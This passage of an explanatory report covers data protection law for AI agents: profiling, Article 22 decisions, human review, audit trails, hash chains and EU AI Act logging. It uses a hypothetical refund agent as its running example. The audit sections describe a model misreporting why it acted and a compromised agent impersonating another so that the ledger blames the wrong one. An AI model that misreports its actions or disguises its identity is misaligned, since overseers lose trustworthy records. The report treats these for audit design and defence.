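The strict rule may also be softer in practice. Reed and colleagues argue that it is closer to a duty of due diligence, because regulators often limit their response when an organisation has followed official guidance and find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. They would keep the deployer mainly responsible but give developers and integrators duties according to their contribution, knowledge and control. Microsoft, which sells AI models and agents, helped to fund their research, but the proposal would place more duties on such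 companies.

Existing law can apply to some developers. CNIL's *AI system development* explains that organisations which jointly decide purposes and means are joint controllers and must define their respective obligations. If the developer of the complaints agent builds in an address-checking service that customers cannot switch off, and uses the results to improve its own product, it has influenced both the means and the purpose and is hard to describe as only a processor. If the developer only offers the service as an option and the company turns it on, the company is the more natural controller.

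So the usual roles probably work for an agent with a defined task and an approved list of services, even if it chooses freely among them. They fit less well when the developer controls choices the deployer cannot see or change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a different objection, that treating the agent as the controller's instrument settles who is liable but not whether a particular action was authorised, proportionate or reversible.

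The uncertainty matters most to people outside these contracts. CIANum notes that people may be unable to find out which agent collected their data, where it went and which controller to contact. The neighbour who signed for the parcel can at least write to the company that sold the lamp. If the company and the developer are joint controllers, Article 26 lets the neighbour exercise their rights against either, whatever the two have agreed.

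## Profiling and automated decisions about people

When the customer with the broken lamp later asked to pay for a sofa in instalments, the company's model read an old complaint, rated the customer a poor credit risk and recommended a refusal. That rating was profiling, an automated evaluation of a person. The refusal may also have been an automated decision, for which the GDPR has stricter rules. Profiling and automated decisions often occur together, but a company can do either without the other.

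Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. An agent that concludes from a customer's three complaints since January that the customer complains to get free goods is profiling, because it is evaluating the customer's reliability. Only looking up the complaints is not profiling.

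Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, with or without profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

| What the complaints agent does | Profiling | Article 22 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Copies an order number into a ticket | No | No |
| Predicts from past orders which lamp a customer would like, and displays it | Yes | No, because the effect is too small |
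| Compares photos of a €2,000 dining table, concludes that the damage happened after delivery, and rejects the claim alone | No | Probably |
| Rates a customer as a credit risk and refuses instalments alone | Yes | Yes |

The claim about the table involves no profiling because the agent evaluates the damage, not the customer. The lamp closely resembles an example in the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). In that example, a video service recommends films by profiling alone, but its decisions typically don't affect viewers enough to count as significant.

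The ICO also excludes software that only applies a rule a person has already set, such as a list of accepted payment cards. A fixed program that rejects complaints about orders over ten years old would probably fall outside the UK rules for the same reason, but a language model that reads the email and judges whether the customer's story is believable would not.

### Profiling that nobody asked for

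Suppose a manager tells the complaints agent only to settle cases quickly. The agent finds that one customer has complained three times in a year, used two delivery addresses and had a card payment fail. It saves the note "Unreliable, possible refund abuse." A faulty batch of lamps, a house move and an expired card would explain the same records.

The agent joined records that employees kept for separate reasons and created a description of this customer as unreliable, which no company database had contained before. The ICO says that agents can rapidly infer new personal information at scale, and that this may be profiling if it evaluates aspects of a person. Giving the agent a separate memory for each purpose would limit where the note can go but wouldn't stop the agent from writing it. The company could instead let the agent save only fixed fields, such as the order number, the fault and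 the outcome.

Some inferences produce specially protected data, for example about health or political opinions. An agent might infer a disability from an order for a walking frame without being asked about health. The ICO tells organisations to assess whether their agent could do this. If it could, they need a valid legal ground for using such data and must make people aware of the possibility, or they can restrict the agent technically. The ICO adds in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), its report on online advertising, that systems may combine conversations, behaviour and other signals to infer things a person would not reasonably expect.

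The AEPD warns that agents researching a subject online can analyse hundreds of sources by themselves and assemble exhaustive reports on individuals without a legitimate basis. An agent that only needs to confirm a customer's address has no reason to produce such a report.

An agent can also profile the people who use it. According to the AEPD, long-term memory, metadata and the logs of each component can together reveal detailed patterns in employees' behaviour. The complaints agent's records might show when a clerk starts work, how long each approval takes and which questions the clerk asks repeatedly. If the company uses those patterns to rate the clerk's performance, it is profiling the clerk, even though it bought the agent to handle complaints. If software then sets the clerk's pay from the rating without meaningful human involvement, Article 22 applies as well.

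### The Article 22 test

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The court set out three conditions, all of which have to be met:

- there is a decision;
- it is based solely on automated processing;
- it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

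The court rejected this argument. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that somebody will repay. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. The score is therefore already a decision when another company "draws strongly" on it in this way.

The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

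This reasoning matters for agents that call outside services. If the complaints agent buys a fraud score and the company refuses refunds to nearly every customer with a high score, the scoring firm may itself be making automated decisions, even though the company issues the refusals. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The argument probably doesn't apply if the company overrules the score in half of all cases, but it could if the company does so only once a year.

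For the third condition, the AEPD looks at whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a long-lasting or permanent impact, or, in the most extreme cases, exclude or discriminate against them. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, which covers the sofa, but it is less clear whether the lamp meets the condition.

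If all three conditions apply, Article 22 prohibits the decision in principle, and the person does not have to invoke the right first. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the decision may be based on specially protected data, such as health data, only if the controller has suitable safeguards and either the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

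### Three versions of the complaints agent

Suppose the company can set up its agent to summarise complaints, to recommend an outcome, or to refuse refunds by itself.

| Version | Is there a decision? | Is it solely automated? | Is the effect significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent summarises, and a clerk reads the file and decides | Yes, by the clerk | No | Irrelevant here |
| The agent recommends a refusal, and a clerk approves it in seconds | Yes | Probably | Depends on the case |
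| The agent refuses alone | Yes | Yes | Depends on the case |

A summary can still determine the outcome of a case if the clerk reads nothing else. If it ends with "fraud risk: high" and clerks refuse almost everyone with that label, the label works much like SCHUFA's score. The SCHUFA case involved separate organisations, and the court relied partly on that separation, so a court might not treat a label inside one company as a decision. The company can avoid the question by leaving such labels out.

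When a clerk approves refusals in seconds, the company can't prove that a human made the decisions just by showing a human name next to each one. Whether the clerk made them depends on what the clerk was able to check and change.

An agent that refuses a refund for a €40 lamp without human involvement meets the first two conditions, so only the effect of the refusal is in dispute. EU consumer law gives buyers rights when goods are faulty, so a customer could argue that the refusal has a legal effect. The company could reply that the right still exists and the customer can go to court. Losing €40 will not change most people's circumstances, but it may affect somebody who has lost their job much more. When decisions affect some people significantly and others less, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to every decision unless they can reliably tell the two groups apart.

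The company would then need one of the three exceptions. It could argue that deciding complaints is part of performing the sales contract, but it is harder to show that an automated refusal is necessary when a clerk could decide the complaint too. A simpler solution is to let the agent approve small refunds on its own and send every proposed refusal to a clerk. If the company receives 200 complaints a day and the agent proposes to refuse 20, a clerk who spends ten minutes on each proposed refusal needs three hours and 20 minutes.

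### What makes human review real

The AEPD lists what an organisation should examine when it assesses human intervention. For the clerk, the criteria come to this:

- **Authority:** the clerk can change the outcome without asking a manager.
- **Competence:** the clerk understands both the complaints process and the agent's limits.
- **Independence:** nobody puts pressure on the clerk to agree with the agent.
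- **Diligence:** the clerk examines the case and does not simply accept the agent's proposal.
- **Information:** the clerk can see the original email, the photos and anything the agent left out.
- **Time:** the clerk has enough of it for each decision.

A clerk may have full formal authority and still fail several of these. Suppose the company expects a decision every minute and requires a written reason only when the clerk disagrees with the agent. Agreeing is then always less work. The company could require a short reason for every refusal, and show the clerk the customer's email before the recommendation. For decisions that greatly affect people, the AEPD suggests a second check by a different person.

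The ICO adds in its draft guidance that the review must cover every decision about a person and happen before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions remain fully automated. Designing the system does not count as reviewing its decisions.

Recent evidence suggests that organisations often overestimate how meaningful their human reviews are. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* quotes the ICO's key finding that many of them likely rely on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* reports that many employers had described their tools as decision support, but that in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement.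 The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

These findings cover organisations' procedures, not how often a trained reviewer with enough time still accepts a wrong recommendation, and rejecting job applicants differs from rejecting complaints. A company therefore has to test its own reviewers. A high approval rate proves little, because a clerk should agree with an agent that is usually right. The company could add 40 fictional complaints with wrong recommendations to a month's work. If the clerk corrects ten of them, the review catches about a quarter of such errors. The test also produces data about the clerk, so the company should tell its staff about it and not use the results to set their pay.

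### What people can demand

The GDPR attaches some rights to profiling and others only to Article 22 decisions.

- **Information:** the controller must tell people that it makes Article 22 decisions, explain the logic involved, and describe the significance and likely consequences. People can also request this information later.
- **Objection:** under Article 21, people can object to profiling based on a legitimate interest or a public task, even if no decision follows. The controller must stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. If the profiling is for direct marketing, it must always stop.
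- **Human intervention and contest:** if the controller relies on a contract or explicit consent for an Article 22 decision, the person can have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

A meaningful human review before the refusal, as described above, takes the decision outside Article 22. If the agent refuses a customer alone, the decision is still automated even if the customer can appeal, and the customer's right to ask for human intervention is a safeguard that applies for that reason.

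A person has to know the reasons for a decision to contest it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice considered how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

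The court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, even if the system is complex, so neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough. For profiling, it might be sufficient to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The court decided that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. A national law cannot rule out access in every such case. The case reached the court over a €10 phone contract, but the dispute was about the explanation, so the court did not have to decide whether losing the contract was significant.

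A useful explanation from the complaints company might read: "We refused the refund because the carrier's photo shows the lamp intact on your doorstep. If it had shown a damaged box, we would have paid." The company can easily write this if a fixed rule made the decision. If a language model made it, the company can't just prompt the model to explain the decision, because such explanations are unreliable.

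To test whether a fact affected a decision, the company could rerun the case with only that fact changed. Suppose the model refuses a customer's request to pay for a sofa in instalments in 18 of 20 runs when the file includes a note about unemployment, but in only 4 of 20 when the note is removed. The note clearly influences the result, even if the model's output gives a different reason. The AEPD recommends recording the configuration, inputs and intermediate data of a decision so that an organisation can repeat it. Twenty runs per complaint would be excessive for minor decisions, but an organisation should not let a model refuse credit if it cannot explain the refusals.

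### The rules in December 2026

The EU, the UK and California now take different approaches to automated decisions.

| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, subject to two restrictions | Allowed after notice, usually with a right to opt out |
| Decisions covered | Legal or similarly significant effects | Legal or similarly significant effects | Finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare |
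| Status | Article 22 in force, unchanged | In force since 5 February 2026 | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package to simplify digital laws, has not changed Article 22. The Commission proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help the complaints company, whose claim of necessity could no longer fail merely because it also employs clerks. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the proposal as a move away from the general ban.

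Governments also seem to have had doubts about the changes to Article 22. An early compromise text in the Council appears to have removed them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The negotiating position the Council announced in October 2026 is not law either. News reports can be confusing because the Omnibus has two parts. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI part on 7 May, but the GDPR amendments are in a separate bill.

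The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. An organisation can now make such decisions on more legal grounds, including its legitimate interests. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

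An organisation may still use specially protected data for these decisions only under narrow conditions, such as explicit consent. It also may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes for which organisations don't have to weigh the effect on individuals. A British version of the company could therefore let its agent refuse instalments on its own, as long as it provides the safeguards. But if the agent inferred an illness from the customer's orders and used it in the decision, the conditions for specially protected data would apply.

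The details are not final. The ICO published its guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026 and still described guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in November. It also plans a statutory code of practice. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, a call for evidence on agents, open until 20 November, will inform that code.

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision reviewed by a human falls outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the AEPD's, but does not list time or independence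 separately.

A business must notify people before it uses the technology for a significant decision, explain its logic on request, and usually let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The regulations count instalment plans as financial services, so they would cover a decision about an instalment plan for the sofa. They probably don't cover a refused refund for a lamp, because complaints about goods are not among the listed decisions.

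## What an audit trail must record and whether it can be trusted

A company can explain an agent's decision to a customer, or correct a mistaken payment, only if it can find out what the agent did. Most agent systems keep logs, but developers usually design them to find software faults, so they may not show who approved a payment or why the agent opened a particular record.

### Logs, traces, lineage and audit trails

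People often use these terms interchangeably, but they describe different records.

| Term | What it is | Example from the complaints agent |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Any record of events that a system writes while it runs | "Refund sent, €40, 09:21" |
| Trace | The connected steps of one run, in order | The agent read the email, looked up the order, asked for a refund and replied |
| Data lineage | The history of a piece of data: what it came from, and what the system later made from it | The refund amount came from an order record and a note in the agent's memory |
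| Audit trail | A protected record from which others can reconstruct who did what, when, with which data and on whose authority | All of the above, plus the refund rule and the clerk's approval, in a store that neither the agent nor the clerk can change |

A trace ends with the run, while lineage can extend over many runs. If the agent settles a complaint in June using a note it wrote in March, the June trace shows that it read the note. The company needs lineage to find the email that the note was based on.

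A company can build an audit trail from logs, traces and lineage. The company must also record who authorised each action, and protect the record from the people and programs whose actions it describes. Developers often neglect this protection. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier work on testing, monitoring and auditing AI systems, and found only two approaches that made changes to the records detectable.

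### Whether accountability depends on records

Nian and colleagues distinguish these concepts:

- Accountability is the goal. An auditor can determine whether the system followed the rules and, if it did not, who or what was responsible.
- Auditability is a property of the system, which has to produce and keep enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this.
- Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from the evidence, checking them against the rules and assigning responsibility.

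A company may have excellent records that nobody audits, or hire an auditor who finds nothing usable. To reach a defensible verdict, the auditor has to know what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A system can fail on just one of these points. For example, a log may list every database query an agent made but leave out the search terms and results, so the auditor knows that the agent searched but not whose data it found.

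The paper's main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is partly true by definition, because Nian and colleagues require the auditor to reach a verdict from the system's record alone. In the legal sense, a company can be accountable without good records. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance, so missing records count against the company. If a company can't show why its agent refused a refund, a court can still order it to pay.

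Evidence can also come from other sources, such as the payment provider's list of refunds or the customer's copy of the reply. Nian and colleagues also tested a way to recover evidence without logs. Their software added a hidden statistical signal to each agent's writing, so an auditor with the key could later work out which agent had written which part of a joint text. In groups of four to six agents, this method attributed about 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, its score for identifying the agents was only 22% to 24%, though other methods reached at most about 4%. The method also can't determine whether an action complied with a rule, and it works only if the developer adds the signal in advance, which is itself a form of record-keeping.

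Without adequate records, outsiders can still hold the company responsible, but often nobody can establish which rule the agent broke or which component failed, so the company doesn't know what to repair. Good records alone don't ensure accountability, since somebody has to read them and have the power to act on what they find.

### The fields of a useful record

Suppose order 4471 was for a lamp at €40 and a table at €270. The customer reports that the lamp arrived broken, and the agent refunds €310. A good record of the refund would contain these fields.

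| Field | Entry for this payment | What the company could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Complaints agent, under its own account | Whether this agent or another one requested the payment |
| Authority | Refund rule 6: an employee must approve refunds over €50 | Whether the payment needed approval |
| Input sources | The customer's email, order 4471, memory note 17 | What information the model had when it chose the amount |
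| Tool call and parameters | Payment tool, order 4471, €310 | Whether the agent or the payment provider got the amount wrong |
| Data touched | Items, prices and payment reference of order 4471 | Whose data the agent used, and how much of it |
| Result | Paid | Whether a second attempt would pay the customer twice |
| Approval | Clerk 12, 09:20, €310, after seeing the agent's summary | Whether the clerk agreed to this amount |
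| Versions | Model, instructions, payment tool and refund policy in use that day | How to repeat the case under the same conditions |
| Time | 3 June, 09:21 | Whether the approval came before the payment |

An audit trail should record both authority and approval, which are easy to confuse. The refund rule is a standing permission that covers thousands of cases, while the clerk's approval covers one payment. If the record contains only the rule, it doesn't show that anybody looked at this case. The clerk's name alone doesn't show that the clerk was entitled to approve the payment.

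### Reconstructing a wrong refund

The company can start with the payment and work backwards.

1. The payment record contains a request for €310 and a payment of €310. The provider paid what the agent asked for, so the mistake happened earlier.
2. Clerk 12 approved €310 a minute before the payment. The clerk's screen displayed only the agent's summary, "Lamp arrived broken. Refund €310", and not the price of the lamp.
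3. When the model proposed the amount, it had the customer's email, the order and memory note 17 as input. The email mentions only the lamp, and the prices in the order are correct.
4. Note 17 reads: "Broken lamps: refund the whole order."
5. The agent wrote note 17 on 12 March, after another customer had demanded a full refund in an email. The refund policy in use that day contains no such rule.

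The agent had apparently turned one customer's demand into a company rule. It overpaid the customer with the broken lamp by €270 and may have made the same mistake in other cases. The company can find any such cases by searching for every refund that had note 17 as an input.

Complete records prove that the model received note 17, but they don't prove that the note caused the wrong amount. The company can test this by running the case again without the note, using the recorded versions. The records also can't show whether the customer who wrote in March was trying to manipulate the agent or was simply angry.

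### When a field is missing

If the payment record did not list its input sources, the company could still complete the first two steps. It would then see an accurate email, an accurate order and a wrong amount, and would probably conclude that the model had miscalculated. It might buy a better model, but note 17 would stay in memory and the new model could make the same mistake.

A missing amount in the approval field causes a different problem. Suppose the clerk remembers approving €40, but the record contains only "approved, 09:20". The company has a rule that an employee must approve the exact amount of every refund over €50. Nobody can tell from this record whether the agent broke the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable. They prove that if the relevant records all lack a field the rule depends on, no one can use them to check the rule, however many events the system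 has logged. They concede that this is "not a deep result", but it implies that a company should first write down the rules it wants to check and then record the fields those rules depend on.

This works for rules with a definite structure, such as "approval before payment". Nian and colleagues leave open how to check a rule such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer", because a list of fields does not show what a reader might infer from a sentence.

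A record can also omit whole steps even when every field is filled in. Suppose one clerk rejected the €310, the agent resubmitted it with a differently worded summary, and a second clerk approved it. If the system logs only successful actions, the record shows a normal approval. Retries, refusals and handovers to other agents therefore need their own entries. Marking the start and end of each stage also helps, because otherwise an auditor can't tell a stage that never happened from one the system failed to record.

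### Records of what happens between tool calls

A log of tool calls would contain the order lookup and the payment, but not the creation of note 17 or its return to the model. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a paper on agents that work through many steps, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that critical failures happen during such transfers of information between the model's input, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world. Each transfer can admit unchecked material, lose something or restore an earlier state incompletely.

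Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, propose a record for each of eight transfers:

- reading material from outside;
- assembling the model's input;
- condensing the input when it gets too long;
- writing to memory;
- merging memories;
- acting on an outside system;
- returning to an earlier state;
- delegating work to another agent.

Every record contains the type and time of the transfer, the component and person responsible, the authorisation, the inputs and outputs with their sources, and the results of any checks. When the software restores an earlier state, it also records which saved versions it used.

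Condensing is one transfer that ordinary logs miss. Suppose an employee tells the agent at the start of a case never to refund more than the price of the damaged item. After 40 emails, the agent's software replaces the older messages with a summary that omits this limit. The agent then refunds €310, which is more than the item's price, although no tool has malfunctioned. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, condensing software kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. If the software records the list of constraints before and after each summary, an investigator can find which summary omitted the limit.

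The proposal also covers the risk that an agent will use one approval for two payments after it crashes and resumes its work. The software should therefore store each approval outside the model's input and count how often the agent has used it.

To test the design, Shah and Kathrotia built software that writes these records and ran it on 240 multi-step tasks. They planted faults, such as an omitted constraint or a reused approval, in 120 of them. They then counted how often the records led to the exact step where the fault began.

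| Records available | Origin of the fault found, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Standard tracing | 13 |
| Tool calls only | 20 |
| Full transfer records | 118 |
| Full records without the sources of inputs and outputs | 58 |
| Full records without authorisations and saved states | 78 |
| Full records without before-and-after comparisons | 100 |

The figure of 118 probably overstates how well the method would work in a real company, because the researchers chose the faults and designed the records to reveal such faults. They acknowledge that live systems need broader tests. The differences between the reduced versions are more informative. Leaving out sources worsened the results most, which fits the example of note 17.

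Storage is a fairly small obstacle. Shah and Kathrotia estimate 512 bytes per event, and their own records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers need about half a megabyte. If the complaints company handles 200 cases a day with 30 transfers each, it writes 6,000 records a day. That is about 3 megabytes a day, or roughly 1.1 gigabytes a year.

These figures cover identifiers, labels and short descriptions, not the full emails and documents, which the software stores separately. Records of agents that work by viewing a screen take far more space if they include complete screenshots, which need hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes for a thousand transfers. An investigator may need those screenshots because a web page can change before anyone looks at it again.

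### Why an agent's own explanation is not an audit record

After the wrong refund, an employee might ask the agent why it paid €310. The model would generate an answer from its input at that moment, which may not include note 17, and could reply that the table was damaged too. If that input still contains a hostile email, the email can influence the explanation as well as the payment.

Shah and Kathrotia have ordinary software write every record at the moment of the transfer, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The software must also record a document's source based on where it fetched the document, because an outsider can write a false origin into the text itself. In one study they cite, this was enough to defeat a simple check, and linking each result to the tool call that produced it solved the problem.

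Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This is somewhat better evidence than a later explanation, since the model produces it before the outcome is known, but it can still omit factors that affected the result. A company may store this reasoning if it labels it as model output. The entry "the model gave this reason" can then be accurate even if the reason is false. Investigators can use the reasoning as a lead and compare it with the recorded inputs.

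### Hash chains

An employee who approved a wrong refund might want to change the record later. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same data always gives the same value, and with a secure function it is practically impossible to find different data that gives the same value. The software calculates a value for each record:

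hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the value for the previous record, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. Each value therefore depends on all earlier records.

Suppose the trail has three records: the clerk's approval, the payment of €310 and the reply to the customer. The software stores h₁, h₂ and h₃. If somebody later changes the amount in the second record to €40 and an auditor recalculates the chain, the second value won't match h₂. The third value won't match h₃ either, because it depends on the second. The auditor can detect the change without knowing the original amount.

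A hash chain reveals tampering only if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the latest hash. Otherwise, someone who controls the whole store could change a record and recalculate every hash after it, or delete the most recent records. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside auditor. It can also add digital signatures, which let others verify that the holder of a secret key approved the records. Nian and colleagues rank signed records above hash-chained ones, and hash-chained ones above records that the software can only add to. But an insider who has the signing key can still sign a false history.

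A hash chain also does not prove that an entry is true or that the record is complete. If faulty software writes €40 when the agent pays €310, the chain preserves the wrong figure. An event that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain. The company can look for missing entries by comparing its trail with records that somebody else keeps. If the payment provider lists 212 refunds for a week and the trail contains 211, the trail is missing one.

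Tamper-evident records do not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it takes effect and writes signed, hash-chained records. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, its records identify the agent that made a call more reliably than the person or agent that originally delegated the task. The evidence comes from the team's own tools, and the team has not yet fully audited a working system.

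### Records that are false from the start

In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) examined an audit trail that looked sound but named the wrong agent. They tested Connexin, a system they had built for clinical research. In that setting, one agent might select patients for a study while another checks doses and a third reviews the results. If a result is wrong, a hospital needs to know which agent produced it.

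The test system had two agents, a worker and a reviewer. Each ran in its own container, an isolated software environment, on its own network. All messages had to pass through a relay, a program that checked whether the sender was allowed to send that type of message to that recipient and recorded its decision in a ledger. The system had passed its own verification tests.

Alzahrani and Alaskar then assumed that an attacker had taken control of the worker. They tried 12 kinds of misuse, 100 times each, first on the original system and then on an improved version. One kind, leaving out credentials, did not apply to the original system because that system had none.

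| Requirement | Successful attempts, original | Successful attempts, improved |
|---|---|---|
| Containment: an agent uses only permitted routes | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Attribution: the system links each action to the right agent | 200 of 200 | 0 of 300 |
| Non-interference: an agent cannot read or alter another's messages | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Protected oversight: an agent cannot read the ledger or send data out directly | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

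Containment never failed, but the audit trail was unreliable. The relay accepted whatever sender name a message contained. When the worker used the reviewer's name, the ledger listed all 100 messages as the reviewer's. When the worker read messages meant for another component, the ledger had no record of it. When the worker marked such messages as handled, the ledger recorded an ordinary confirmation but not who had sent it.

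An investigator who relied on this ledger would have blamed the reviewer, and might have replaced its model while the compromised worker kept running. A hash chain would not have helped, since nobody changed the entries after the relay wrote them. Alzahrani and Alaskar argue that trusting a wrong log is arguably worse than having no log, because it makes people confident in false conclusions.

In the improved version, each agent has its own credential, which the relay uses to identify the sender. The relay also rejects repeated or outdated requests, lets only the owner of a mailbox read it, and shows the ledger only to the operator. The agents' networks have no connection to the internet. When the relay refuses a request, it records both the identity it verified and the one the sender claimed, so an investigator can see who tried to pose as whom.

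The changes to the relay took about 80 lines of code, and few companies would notice the slowdown. For small messages, the delay the relay adds compared with direct sending rose from 0.29 to 0.53 milliseconds. With 16 simultaneous senders, its throughput fell 8%, from 706 to 651 messages a second.

The test used a script instead of a language model, so it shows what a compromised agent could do but not how often a real one would. It involved only two agents on one computer, and the researchers tried the improved version only against the misuse it was meant to stop. The credentials also have to stay secret. If the worker found the reviewer's credential in a settings file, the ledger would again name the wrong agent.

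The complaints company can apply the same test if one agent summarises emails and another makes payments. It should give each agent a separate account, take their identities from those accounts, and have a security tester act as a compromised agent. The tester should then check what the trail contains as well as whether the system blocked the attempts. The AEPD also lists traceability and identity management among the controls an organisation should design into its agents.

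### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit assessment (Annex III). An agent that refunds broken lamps is not listed, but one that assesses whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments probably is.

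Under the Act, a provider is a company or person that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use can be both.

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the design of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
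| 19 | Providers | Keep these logs, if they control them, for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* defines the logs mainly by their purpose. They must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on sale and while it is in use. The Act requires specific fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

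activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep logs for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets nearly the same duty for deployers. Under both articles, financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, now law, postponed them. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. In the amending regulation, the European Union attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards and national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated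 in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

A provider that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Agents may lose this exemption quickly because their developers often replace models and add tools, though not every update is a significant design change. The Commission can also limit specific duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, if those laws protect people at least as well.

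The Act doesn't specify much of what an audit trail must contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the refund case, such a log would show the payment but not that the clerk saw only a summary. Article 12 also doesn't mention hash chains or verified identities. The Act's separate cybersecurity requirements may cover protecting logs, but Alzahrani and Alaskar's ledger shows that a system can record events automatically and still attribute them to the wrong agent.

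## Logs and memory as personal data in their own right

The record of the €310 refund shows who approved the payment and which rule applied. It also contains a customer's email, their order and the minute clerk 12 approved the amount, so the GDPR applies to it as it does to the customer database. A complete log helps the company show that it handles data lawfully, but makes it harder to comply with data minimisation and with storage limitation, the GDPR's rule that an organisation may keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires.

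The AEPD describes three sides of a log, depending on how an organisation uses it:

- As a safeguard, it lets others trace, repeat and audit what the agent did, and it deters abuse.
- As surveillance, it collects more about the people using the system than privacy and security justify. The complaints log could show how often a customer mentions money trouble, as well as the clerks' working habits.
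- As a target, it can leak or serve another purpose. Staff who manage the log may break confidentiality, attackers may steal it, or the company may use it to adjust a language model.

### Why a shared model service gathers so much

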